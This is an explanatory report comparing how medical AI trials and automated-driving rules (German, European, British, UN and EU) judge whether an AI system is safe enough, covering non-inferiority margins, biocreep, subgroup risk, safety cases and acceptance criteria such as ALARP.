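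Medical AI usually helps by saving doctors' time. In Britain, where the shortage of clinical radiologists is 30% and forecast to reach 40% by 2028, saving their time could benefit many patients. But a patient whose tumour the system misses may gain nothing from the time saved. This differs from a drug that is slightly weaker but has fewer side effects, where the same patient bears the loss and gets the benefit.

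### Trials of AI systems

MASAI, a Swedish trial, is the largest randomised test of AI in breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported its main result. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to AI-supported screening. The AI system sent each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them detect suspicious areas.

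The main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled scan. The margin was 20%, so the trial had to show that the rate with AI was less than 1.2 times the standard rate. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The AI-supported method narrowly passed because the upper end of that interval was below 1.2.

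ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported that AI-supported screening cuts later diagnoses by 12%. That is the trial's best estimate, but the interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the trial did not establish that interval cancers fell. The evidence of improvement is better for sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds, which was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. The share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists also had 44.2% less reading to do, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. MASAI therefore offers a clear advantage with no sign of a loss on average, although it can't rule out a modest one.

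A radiologist still read every scan in MASAI. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) tested, among other arrangements, AI as the only initial reader, with radiologists still discussing the scans it flagged. This arrangement detected 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists, with an interval of 0.93 to 1.04. It counted as non-inferior even though its estimate was slightly worse.

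AI has also replaced people more completely. *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program* (Mathioudakis, Lalani, Abusamaan et al., 2025) reports a trial that randomly referred 368 adults with prediabetes to human coaches or to a fully automated programme that used an app and a digital scale. After a year, 31.7% of the AI group and 31.9% of the human group had met a combined target for weight, exercise and blood sugar. The lower confidence limit for the difference was −8.2 percentage points, well inside the trial's margin of −15.

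That margin is hard to interpret because the trial had no group without coaching. If 20% of participants would have met the target on their own, human coaching added only about 12 points, and an app that did nothing could have fallen within the 15-point margin. Even with the limit of −8.2, the app could have lost two-thirds of the benefit. The comparison also included people who never started the programme. More people started in the AI group (93.4%) than in the human group (82.7%), so easier access may have made up for weaker coaching.

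A finding of "no significant difference" doesn't show non-inferiority. In Kenya, clinical officers at 16 primary care facilities saw patients with or without help from a language model. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports that treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the assisted group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of the AI, with an interval of 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial found no significant improvement. If the researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 1.20 in advance, the result would have met it. Setting one afterwards would prove little, since they could choose a margin the result already met.

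Failing a non-inferiority test doesn't show that a system is worse. *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* tested AI help in recognising a serious type of heart attack, with margins of five points for sensitivity and specificity. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom doctors correctly clear. Sensitivity passed, but specificity failed because its interval extended to a loss of 10.7 points. The false alarm rate may not have risen at all, but the study was too imprecise to rule out a large rise.

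A separate margin for each kind of error also lets a system make more of one kind in exchange for fewer of the other. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Google's system found 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Its specificity was 94.3%, compared with the reader's 95.2%, and it passed as not unacceptably worse under a 5% margin. For every 1,000 women without cancer, the system on its own would have flagged about nine more than the human reader.

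### Who is behind the average

Non-inferiority trials compare group averages, so they do not identify who is newly harmed. By the limits set out earlier, MASAI's results are compatible with any share of the interval cancers in the AI group being new, from none to all.

Similar average performance can hide differences in individual cases. In a German study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists and an AI system read the same scans from 15,356 women. Together they found 115 cancers. The radiologists caught 105 and the AI system caught 102, but the AI system missed 13 cancers that the radiologists caught and caught 10 that they missed.

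Four of the 13 cancers that the AI system missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type. All nine of the invasive cancers that only the system found were of a less aggressive type. Because the AI was an extra reader, no woman lost a diagnosis. If it had replaced both radiologists, a missed triple-negative tumour and a newly found slow-growing one would have cancelled out in a count of detected cancers.

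Testing each group separately would bring the trial closer to the group-by-group bar, but most groups are too small to give a precise enough result. In the worked example, a group with 500 diseased patients per arm and the same miss rates would have an interval of about −2.5 to +2.9 points, far too wide for a one-point margin.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, ran into this problem with old scans from 45,602 women at two British screening centres. They compared the usual two human readers with one human and an AI system, and had pairs of readers settle the cases that needed a further decision. Sensitivity was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% without, comfortably inside a five-point margin. (Both figures are low because the study also counted cancers that came to light over the following 39 months.)

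They then examined 29 subgroups, 25 of which had fewer than 300 women with cancer. Among 35 women with cancer who were scanned on Siemens machines, sensitivity was 5.7 points lower with AI, a difference of two cancers. Among 83 whose ethnicity was not recorded, it was 6.0 points lower, a difference of five cancers. Both drops exceed the five-point margin that the study as a whole met, but both intervals include no loss. Warren and colleagues saw no notable differences between groups overall. Their data can't show whether women scanned on Siemens machines faced an extra risk or the two-cancer difference was due to chance.

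Larger trials would only partly solve this. If an AI system were exactly as good as doctors in each of ten separate groups, and each group had its own full-sized trial with a 90% chance of passing, the chance of passing all ten would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A regulator who required proof of non-inferiority in every group would therefore reject most such systems, even though they harm no group. Requiring only that no group show clear evidence of harm would lead the regulator to approve some systems that do real harm in small groups.

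### Losing one margin at a time

Small losses can also add up across trials. Suppose doctors miss 5% of cases and a regulator, allowing a margin of one percentage point, approves an AI system that misses 6%. If each approved system becomes the comparator for the next, the second could miss 7% and the third 8%. Each is within one point of its predecessor, but the third misses 60% more cases than the doctors. Researchers call this biocreep. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe it as a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the control for the next generation of trials.

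Three systems in a row are very unlikely to pass if each loses the full margin, because a system exactly one point worse than its comparator passes only 2.5% of the time. But with 10,000 diseased patients per arm, a system 0.2 points worse passes about 73% of the time, and three such systems in a row would all pass about 36% of the time. For three systems each half a point worse, the figure is about 4%. That chance would rise if many developers submitted systems and the regulator kept using whichever passed as the next comparator.

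It is less clear how often this happens in practice. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, an observational study of registered and published trials, concludes that margins do not prevent treatments from becoming less effective on average. The review of heart trials singles out stents and valves as a particular concern, because manufacturers may test each generation only against the one before.

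Medical software can drift in the same way. Many AI devices reach the American market through a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. That device may itself have qualified by comparison with an older one. Manufacturers often show equivalence without a clinical trial, so there may be no numerical margin to limit the loss at each step.

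One remedy is to keep the reference fixed. In the example, every later system would have to stay within one point of the doctors' original 5%. *A victim of its own progress*, which discusses migraine drugs, similarly recommends that researchers base margins at least partly on the comparator's original placebo-controlled trials. The FDA suggests that when related drugs differ considerably in effect, it may be reasonable to choose the strongest as the comparator.

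Trials of AI systems could use stored scans that doctors have already read, like those described earlier, as a fixed reference even when few doctors still read scans unaided. But scanners and patients change, so a system that does well on scans from 2026 might do worse on scans from 2036, and the constancy assumption would again be a problem.

Regulators can also set absolute requirements. *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma* describes a randomised trial in which AI classifying bowel polyps on its own was non-inferior to doctors with AI help. Accuracy was limited in both groups, and according to the review, matching a modest comparator doesn't show that a system meets the thresholds specialists have set for leaving a polyp in place or skipping laboratory tests. An absolute threshold stays the same when the comparator gets worse, but somebody has to raise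 it if medicine improves.

The most direct protection is to require superiority, which amounts to the aggregate bar plus statistical proof. If each system has to be better than the last, the average can get worse only when a trial gives a false positive. Superiority trials also don't depend on how well the comparator worked in the past. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* recommends them especially where no well-established standard treatment exists, since matching an unproven treatment shows little about whether the new one works.

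Requiring superiority would keep out systems that are as accurate as doctors and much cheaper, as well as some that are probably better. The MASAI trial would have failed this requirement on its main outcome, even though the women in its AI group had fewer interval cancers and their radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

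## What do the ethics codes and laws for automated driving require?

The ethics codes and laws for automated driving contain few numerical margins like those medical researchers fix before a non-inferiority trial. Most state a principle, such as that a vehicle must be at least as safe as a careful driver, and leave the manufacturer to show that its vehicle complies. Which of the three bars a rule matches depends on what it compares (single situations, kinds of road user or a whole fleet), what it compares them with, and whether it lets one person's gain make up for another's loss. The rules are often vaguest on the last point.

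### The German rules

In 2016 Germany's transport ministry convened a commission, chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, to write ethical guidelines for automated driving. Its members included philosophers, lawyers, a bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The commission produced 20 rules (Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, 2017).

Under Rule 2, an automated system can be licensed only if it is expected to bring "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving", which the commission calls a positive balance of risks. This is an aggregate bar. It compares total harm with that of human driving in general, without excluding drunk or distracted drivers. The rule doesn't specify how large the reduction must be.

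Rule 3 adds that technologically unavoidable residual risks, meaning those that remain after all safety measures, are no reason to keep automated vehicles off the road if the balance is positive. The system in the worked example, which cut failures from 50 to 20 but newly harmed eight people, could therefore get a licence. But Rule 3 applies only to unavoidable risks, and Rule 5 calls for preventing accidents wherever practically possible, for instance by restricting vehicles to traffic environments they can handle. A manufacturer that left an easily fixed hazard in place would break Rule 5 even if its vehicles reduced total harm.

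The aggregate reasoning can also create a duty to deploy. Under Rule 6, introducing more highly automated systems may be ethically mandated if they can prevent harm that now occurs. But the commission called an obligation to use them ethically questionable and wrote that a general gain in safety alone could not justify it.

When an accident has become unavoidable, Rule 9 prohibits any distinction based on age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another. Under the rule, those involved in creating the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who are not involved, so a car could not swerve onto the pavement and kill a bystander to save its two passengers.

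Rules 2 and 9 govern different decisions, so they are compatible even though a licensing test based on total harm accepts some victims in return for sparing others. Under Rule 2, the licensing authority compares two patterns of risk before anyone knows who will be hurt. Rule 9 covers emergencies, in which the car's software would select a victim from among the people in front of it.

The German rules restrict how harm comes about as well as how much of it there is. Suppose a fleet cuts annual deaths from 100 to 60, and 15 of the 60 would have lived if humans had been driving. The fleet could still satisfy both rules if those 15 died because the cars detected them too late. But it would violate Rule 9, with the same death toll, if the software steered into them to save more people.

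The commission based this position partly on a 2006 judgment in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court overturned a law that would have let the armed forces shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court reasoned that sacrificing the innocent people on board would treat them as mere instruments for saving others. The commission acknowledged that lawyers and philosophers dispute this reasoning, but thought lawmakers should follow it.

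Rule 9 says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". The commission explains that engineers write the program before anyone can identify the victims, so a program that lowers everyone's risk is in the interest even of those it later harms. The commission compares this with compulsory vaccination, but requires the programming to reduce the risk to every road user "in equal measure".

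That condition is stricter than the group-by-group bar, and it isn't clear how to apply it. Suppose that with human drivers, a pedestrian's risk of injury is 4 in a million per trip and a car passenger's is 2. A program that lowered these to 3 and 1 would take the same amount off each, while one that lowered them to 2 and 1 would cut each by half. The commission doesn't explain which counts as equal. A program that lowered them to 3.9 and 0.5 would raise neither group's risk but would fail the condition on either reading.

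The commission applies this condition to programming, not licensing, so a fleet that reduced total deaths while endangering pedestrians could still show a positive balance of risks. Rule 1 makes better safety for all road users the primary purpose of automation, and Rule 5 calls for driving that poses as little risk as possible to vulnerable people, but neither rule sets a limit on the risk to each group.

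The commission did not settle what a system should do when several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many to save. It thought it reasonable to choose the action that leads to the fewest deaths, but its members could not fully agree and asked for further study. They also held that a death caused by an automated system remains a wrong even when the manufacturer is not liable for it. They compared this to an airbag that inflates improperly and kills someone, although its maker had done everything that could reasonably be expected.

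### The European recommendations

The German approach depends on being able to tell when an emergency begins. But a car makes small trade-offs between risks throughout a journey, such as moving closer to oncoming traffic to give a cyclist more room. In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a report by expert advisers to the European Commission, Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues (2020) doubted that anyone could pinpoint when ordinary risk management turns into a dilemma. They agreed that letting a car actively choose which individual to hit may be impermissible. But their Recommendation 6 treats a car's behaviour in a dilemma as acceptable by default if the car followed their principles up to the crash and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented it.

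Their main protection for individuals is therefore in how vehicles distribute risk during ordinary driving. Recommendation 1 requires, at a minimum, that automated vehicles not increase physical harm to their users or to other road users, compared with a benchmark based on conventional driving. This is slightly looser on total harm than the German rule, which requires a reduction. The recommendation also applies a bar group by group, so that no category of road user, such as pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or vehicle passengers, should be more at risk than under the same benchmark.

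Bonnefon and colleagues also hold that other kinds of benefit, such as cleaner air or shorter traffic jams, cannot make up for more injuries. A Kaldor-Hicks test would put all of these on the same scale.

Each new model or update has to meet the recommendation separately. Suppose human drivers cause 50 injuries per 100 million kilometres. A company's older models cause 30 injuries per 100 million kilometres and drive 900 million kilometres, while its new model causes 80 per 100 million and drives 100 million. The company's average rate is 35, which is better than the human rate, but the new model doesn't meet the recommendation because its own rate is worse.

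This rule compares a system with conventional driving, not with the previous software version. An update that raised the older models' rate from 30 to 45 people injured per 100 million kilometres could therefore pass. The fixed comparison stops small losses from adding up, as they can in medical trials, until the system falls below the human standard, but it doesn't stop a good system from getting worse. Bonnefon and colleagues separately call for continuous monitoring and improvement.

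Proving that an update passes would be hard. If human drivers injured one cyclist every 10 million kilometres, an update would have to cover about 30 million kilometres without injuring any to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower, and the company might well have replaced the update by then. Bonnefon and colleagues accept that conclusive statistics on injuries and deaths may take decades, because these events are rare, automated vehicles are few and many crashes go unreported. They suggest also measuring near-collisions and the performance of particular functions, such as how reliably a car recognises traffic lights.

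They also warn against unfair comparisons. Companies may test their vehicles mostly in good weather, and drivers use partly automated functions mainly on motorways, where crashes are less common anyway. A new automated car may also have better brakes or other safety features unrelated to automation, so it should be compared with conventional cars that have the same features.

Recommendation 5 proposes using automated vehicles to reduce existing inequalities as well as preventing new ones. Researchers would compare each group's share of the harm with its share of the time spent on the road. For example, if cyclists accounted for 10% of that time and 25% of deaths, the ratio would be 2.5. Policymakers could then require manufacturers to show how their vehicles would lower this ratio, perhaps by slowing down near cyclists or giving them more space.

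The extra protection must not raise the total harm to another category above its current level. The table gives annual injuries with human drivers and with three imaginary systems, assuming everyone travels as much as before.

| | Human drivers | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car occupants | 60 | 30 | 45 | 65 |
| Cyclists | 40 | 35 | 20 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 65 | 65 | 70 |

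All three systems pass an aggregate bar. Systems 1 and 2 also meet Recommendation 1, and System 2 is preferable under Recommendation 5 because it does more for cyclists. System 3 fails Recommendation 1 because it injures more car occupants than human drivers do, even though it spares 35 cyclists. Designers may therefore give up some of one group's gain to help another, but may not make any group worse off than it was with human drivers.

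How well a group-by-group bar protects people depends on how the categories are drawn. Bonnefon and colleagues suggest that cars might need to take more care around children, wheelchair users and people with impaired sight, but extra injuries to these groups would not show up in the four categories they give as examples in Recommendation 1.

### The British Act and draft principles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes the careful and competent driver a legal standard. It requires a statement of safety principles with the two aims already mentioned, matching such drivers and making Britain's roads safer overall. The Transport Secretary must have "particular regard" to the statement when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, and must report each year on how authorised vehicles perform. The Secretary therefore assesses a vehicle before authorisation and a fleet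 afterwards.

The Act would allow a standard higher than that of a careful and competent driver. In the draft published on 17 June 2026, the Department for Transport proposed making equivalence to such a driver the minimum. It argued that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, and that a higher standard would add to international requirements and delay the vehicles' safety benefits. In an earlier government consultation, 56% of respondents favoured the careful and competent standard and 39% opposed it. Some critics wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that automated vehicles could meet this one at all.

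The department wrote that it would be unrealistic to expect automated vehicles to have no collisions, and that they may introduce different risks from those of human drivers. The second point is hard to reconcile with a case-by-case bar, because a new kind of risk will usually harm somebody whom a human driver would not have harmed.

The draft has ten principles. Most describe what a good driver does: follow traffic law, keep control of the vehicle, anticipate hazards, adapt to the road and the weather, behave predictably, and interact safely with other road users and the emergency services. Others are specific to automation, such as operating only within the vehicle's design limits. Principle 10 comes closest to defining the comparator. Under it, any human data used for comparison should come from similar places and circumstances, and should sufficiently represent British drivers who are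 unimpaired, undistracted and obey the rules. Ordinary crash statistics would not meet that description, because they also include drivers who are impaired, distracted or breaking the rules.

The department chose to assess behaviour because assessors can test it before authorisation, using simulations, tracks and real roads. Participants in its public workshops also found it easier to describe careful driving in terms of behaviour. After a crash, the same list could help the government judge whether a vehicle had driven acceptably and whether to impose a sanction. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has worked with the vehicle certification agency to adapt the framework that driving examiners use, initially to assess commercial pilot schemes.

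Some people had suggested a numerical target instead, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department rejected this for several reasons. Early deployments would be too small to produce statistically significant results. Risk varies between types of road, local data are often limited, and problems in some police forces have made regional collision records unreliable. Deaths and injuries can also be counted only after vehicles have been on the road, which is too late to help decide whether to allow them there.

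These are good reasons not to rely on crash counts at authorisation, but they leave the department assuming that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, automated vehicles collectively will be as safe as such drivers and the roads will become safer overall. The department cannot test this assumption at that stage, because a vehicle could behave perfectly in 10,000 test scenarios and still fail dangerously in a situation that arises once in a million trips.

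The effect on road safety also depends on how people use the vehicles. If automated cars had 30% fewer crashes per mile than the traffic they replaced, but cheap rides led people to travel 50% more miles, crashes would rise by 5% (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05). The vehicles might then meet the Act's first aim but not its second. The reverse is also possible, because a vehicle slightly worse than a careful driver could make the roads safer if it mainly replaced drunk drivers. The annual reports are meant to assess both aims, but they can reveal a problem only after it has occurred.

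Principle 6 covers how risk is distributed. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* notes that the Law Commission recommended in 2022 that automated vehicles avoid transferring risk to vulnerable groups. The draft principle says that vehicles should improve safety "for all" but rules out only a "disproportionate" increase in a group's risk.

The British wording is weaker than the European recommendation, which allows no increase for any category. Under the European wording, System 3 in the table fails because injuries to car occupants rise from 60 to 65. Under the British wording, the Transport Secretary would have to decide whether the rise was disproportionate, and the draft doesn't specify to what. If it means out of proportion to the benefit, one group's gain could offset another's loss, and five extra injuries might be acceptable in return for sparing 35 cyclists.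 If it means out of line with what happens to other groups, any rise for car occupants might count as disproportionate when cyclists' injuries were falling.

Principle 6 is also only one of ten considerations that the Transport Secretary must take into account, so a vehicle that did poorly on it would not automatically be refused. Principle 7 calls for particular care around pedestrians, cyclists, children and others most at risk, but unlike Recommendation 5, it doesn't call for manufacturers to narrow the existing gap in risk.

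The wording could still change. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the government does not appear to have published its decision by early December. The transport technology association ITS UK called the draft "a strong and sensible foundation" in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026).

### The United Nations and European Union rules

The international requirements the department wants to match are mainly new United Nations rules. A UN forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, as The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reported. The rules consist of a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals, and a global technical regulation that also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

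Neither version automatically became law everywhere that day. According to a United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July, the first will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object, so it could take effect at the end of January 2027. Each country decides how much of the global technical regulation to put into national law. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), thought the United States almost certainly would not adopt the text as its own regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's representative described a national regulation that builds on the draft with more detailed provisions.

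The central sentence of the draft UN regulation, as quoted by the Department for Transport, says that "as a general concept" an automated driving system must be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation* summarises a second requirement as operating without unreasonable risk to occupants or other road users. The two requirements can lead to different conclusions about the same risk. A hazard that careful human drivers also create might still be unreasonable if a manufacturer could easily remove it, while a risk that is new to automated vehicles might be reasonable if it is small and hard to eliminate.

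Like the other standards that specify only a point of comparison, this one doesn't settle whether a gain for one group can offset a loss to another. An approval authority might judge an extra risk to motorcyclists unreasonable, but the general standard doesn't require it to.

Some of the detailed requirements apply to individual events. Sidley's account of the January draft of the global technical regulation quotes a requirement that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". This rule doesn't compare the system with any other driver. Taken literally, it is stricter than the case-by-case bar in one respect, because it forbids a system to cause a collision even where a human would have caused the same one. It is looser in another, because a system doesn't break it by failing to avoid a collision that another driver causes, even if a skilled human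 would have avoided it. The system may still have broken other rules on responding to hazards and reducing the severity of crashes.

The draft requires manufacturers to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. It sets no numerical performance thresholds. Manufacturers must also define the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the vehicle is designed to drive itself. After deployment, they must keep monitoring and reporting on performance (UN News, 2026).

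Which bar a vehicle has to meet can therefore depend on how its manufacturer interprets "competent and careful". Britain proposed explanatory wording in May 2026 that allows at least two approaches, according to GlobalAutoRegs. One uses a reference driver, such as the simulated human in Waymo's analysis of the Santa Monica crash, which makes it possible to compare results one situation at a time. Another checks whether the vehicle behaves as a careful driver should, which may involve no comparison of results. Manufacturers may also use data on whole populations of drivers, which would bring the standard back towards an average.

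Official guidance may not arrive until after the regulation takes effect. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the guidance's possible adoption date.

An older UN rule, Regulation 157, makes a comparison by situation. Adopted in 2021, it covers systems that drive in limited conditions and can hand control back to a person. According to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, the regulation provides two driver models for three types of motorway event. The models separate preventable scenarios, in which the automated system is expected to avoid an accident, from the rest.

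Suppose another car pulls into the lane ahead, travelling 10 metres per second more slowly and holding its speed. A model driver takes one second to respond, then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. These figures are illustrative. The gap shrinks by 10 metres before the driver brakes and by another 8.3 metres before the speeds match. If the other car pulled in 25 metres ahead, the model driver would avoid it, so the automated system must too. If it pulled in 15 metres ahead, the model driver would hit it, so the system could also hit it without failing the test.

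This is very close to a case-by-case bar. In the notation of the worked example, it requires *a* ≤ *h* in every scenario tested, so avoiding a hundred unpreventable crashes would not make up for one preventable crash. Regulators can apply it because they have replaced the unknown counterfactual with a formula. As with Waymo's simulated driver, the result depends on the accuracy of that formula, which is much easier to write for a car changing lanes on a motorway than for a child running into a city street.

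The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, require documents demonstrating that a system is "free of unreasonable safety risks" to occupants and other road users, in the relevant scenarios and throughout the system's lifetime. The draft also referred to competently and carefully driven manual vehicles and to the state of the art in technology. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) welcomed this comparison but wanted the minimum safety level to cover serious injuries as well as deaths, and to become stricter over time. A standard that includes the state of the art could become stricter as automated vehicles improve, even if human drivers stay the same.

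| Document | What it compares | Comparator | Can one person's gain offset another's loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German rules on licensing (2017) | Total harm | Human driving in general | Yes, if the remaining risks are technologically unavoidable |
| German rule on emergencies (2017) | The people at risk in one unavoidable crash | None | No, though the commission did not settle cases where several people are already in danger |
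| European recommendations (2020) | Harm to each category of road user, for each model or update | A benchmark based on conventional driving | Not between categories, but possibly within one |
| British Act (2024) and draft principles (2026) | A vehicle's behaviour before authorisation and the fleet's record afterwards | Careful and competent drivers, and road safety without automated vehicles | Possibly, unless the increase in a group's risk is disproportionate |
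| UN Regulation 157 (2021) | Each scenario, for three types of motorway event | A modelled driver | No, within the scenarios tested |
| UN rules adopted in June 2026 | Depends partly on the manufacturer's method | A competent and careful driver, plus a limit of "unreasonable risk" | The general standard leaves this open |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Safety in relevant scenarios over the system's lifetime | A limit of "unreasonable" risk; the draft also referred to careful human driving | The general standard leaves this open |

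## How do safety cases limit single hazards as well as the total?

The safety case that the new UN rules require can limit both the total harm a system does and the harm from each hazard. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues, 2023) explains that a safety case consists of a goal, an argument and evidence. The goal is a claim, for example that a vehicle is acceptably safe on a certain route. Engineers break this claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to test. The argument is the reasoning that the larger claim follows from the smaller ones. The evidence includes test results, design documents and operating records.

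Suppose a company wants to run a driverless shuttle on a bus route where human drivers injure three people per million miles. Its main claim is that the shuttle is acceptably safe on this route, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. The table shows some of the claims that support it, with invented limits.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Total harm: fewer than 3 injuries per million miles | Adding up the risk from every kind of situation on the route gives a figure below the human one | Simulations, checked against track and road tests |
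| Pedestrians hidden by parked vehicles: at most 0.5 injuries per million miles | The shuttle slows down where its view is blocked, so it can usually stop in time | Track tests with dummies, speed records from the route |
| Brake faults: at most 0.5 injuries per million miles | A second braking system takes over if the main one fails | Tests with deliberate faults, failure rates of parts |
| Heavy rain: at most 0.5 injuries per million miles | The shuttle detects rain beyond its design limits and stops somewhere safe | Weather tests, records of past stops |

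If hidden pedestrians account for 0.8 injuries per million miles and all other hazards together for 1.0, the total of 1.8 is well below the human figure. But the claim about hidden pedestrians is false, so the safety case fails. A different design might have eight hazards that each cause 0.4 injuries. Every hazard would then be within its limit, but the total would be 3.2, worse than human drivers. The company therefore needs both kinds of claim. If *r*ᵢ is the harm from hazard *i*, *c*ᵢ its limit and *T* the limit on the total, the shuttle must satisfy:

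*r*ᵢ ≤ *c*ᵢ for every hazard, and Σ *r*ᵢ < *T*

*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes how to estimate total risk. Engineers multiply each scenario's frequency by the probability of a crash and the severity of the consequences, then add up the results across scenarios. If a hidden pedestrian steps out 200 times per million miles and the shuttle injures one in 250 of them, that scenario contributes 0.8 injuries per million miles.

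The evidence a manufacturer provides depends on the requirement. It can supply a table of tests passed and failed for a precise rule, such as a minimum following distance. For a general requirement, such as avoiding all foreseeable and preventable collisions, the manufacturer must also argue which collisions count as preventable. Op den Camp and de Gelder call the question of what a safe and competent human could have prevented an important research topic.

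A total also leaves out hazards that nobody has thought of. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* warns that there may be a great many hazards, each very rare. Suppose a thousand unlisted hazards each injure one person per billion miles. Testing would probably reveal few of them, but together they would raise the shuttle's total from 1.8 to 2.8 injuries per million miles.

### How engineers choose the limits

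Engineers use acceptance criteria to set the limits in a safety case, because the case's structure doesn't determine what they should be. Several of these criteria come from other industries.

GAMAB, short for the French for "globally at least as good", comes from the railways. Op den Camp and de Gelder say it requires a new system to be safer than existing or previous ones, although "at least as good" would permit equal safety. The bar is an aggregate one because "globally" refers to the system as a whole, so a new train could be worse in tunnels if it were sufficiently better elsewhere.

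Positive risk balance, the German rule for licensing automated cars, applies the same reasoning to human driving. Op den Camp and de Gelder's version compares the automated car with a state-of-the-art vehicle driven by a human, a more demanding standard than the average car on the road.

The minimum endogenous mortality principle limits the risk that a new technology may add to any one person's life. Railway engineers start from the lowest death rate of any age group, children aged 5 to 15, which they conventionally set at 2 in 10,000 a year. A new system may add at most a twentieth of that, or 1 in 100,000 a year. The cap applies to each person's risk before anyone knows who will be harmed, and it doesn't depend on how dangerous the old system was.

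For driving, the cap can be much stricter than a positive risk balance. The United States has about one road death per 74 million miles. Someone who travelled 10,000 miles a year and bore all of that risk alone would face a 1 in 7,400 chance of death each year. A vehicle ten times safer would lower this to 1 in 74,000, which is still above the cap of 1 in 100,000. The cap can also be looser than the group-by-group bar. It would allow a system to raise somebody's risk from nothing to 1 in 100,000, which the group-by-group bar would forbid if that person belonged to a defined group whose risk rose.

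ALARP, the main British criterion, requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". A company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose the shuttle already meets its limit for hidden pedestrians, but a £2,000 sensor would prevent another 0.2 injuries per million miles. Over a lifetime of 500,000 miles, the sensor would prevent 0.1 injuries, at £20,000 per injury. The company would probably have to fit it, no matter how much safer the shuttle already was than human drivers. It probably would not have to fit a £2 million sensor that prevented the same number of injuries.

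*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) proposes also using ALARP to help engineers decide when to stop looking for dangerous scenarios. But that requires an estimate of the harm from scenarios they haven't found, and data on human driving may not show how automated vehicles will fail.

| Criterion | What it limits | Comparator | Closest bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAMAB | Total risk | The existing system | Aggregate |
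| Positive risk balance | Total harm | Human driving | Aggregate |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | Added risk of death to each person | None, only a fixed cap | None exactly; like the group-by-group bar, it protects people from bearing too much risk |
| ALARP | Each risk that a company could reasonably reduce further | The same system with more safety measures | None |

None of these criteria is the same as the case-by-case bar. ALARP comes closest to examining failures one at a time, but it compares the machine with a better version of itself, so it doesn't test whether a human would have avoided a particular crash.

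### A procedure from medicine

In 2022, engineers at BMW proposed a way to demonstrate a positive risk balance, adapted from a procedure that European medicines regulators developed for weighing a drug's benefits against its risks. In the procedure, called PrOACT-URL after its eight steps, the manufacturer defines the problem, sets objectives, lists alternatives, estimates their consequences, weighs the trade-offs and reports the uncertainty. The regulator then considers how much risk to tolerate and how the decision fits with related ones. The engineers chose this model partly because drug companies, like carmakers, have limited data before launch and must keep watching for rare harms afterwards.

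They measure safety by the average distance between crashes. On German motorways, the yearly average for fatal crashes involving cars ranged from 591 million to 782 million kilometres over the period they examined. They therefore suggest averaging five years and setting the target two standard deviations above that average. If the average were 680 million kilometres and the standard deviation 80 million, an automated car would have to average 840 million kilometres between fatal crashes. They also recommend a further safety factor to allow for uncertainty about sensors, simulations and rare events.

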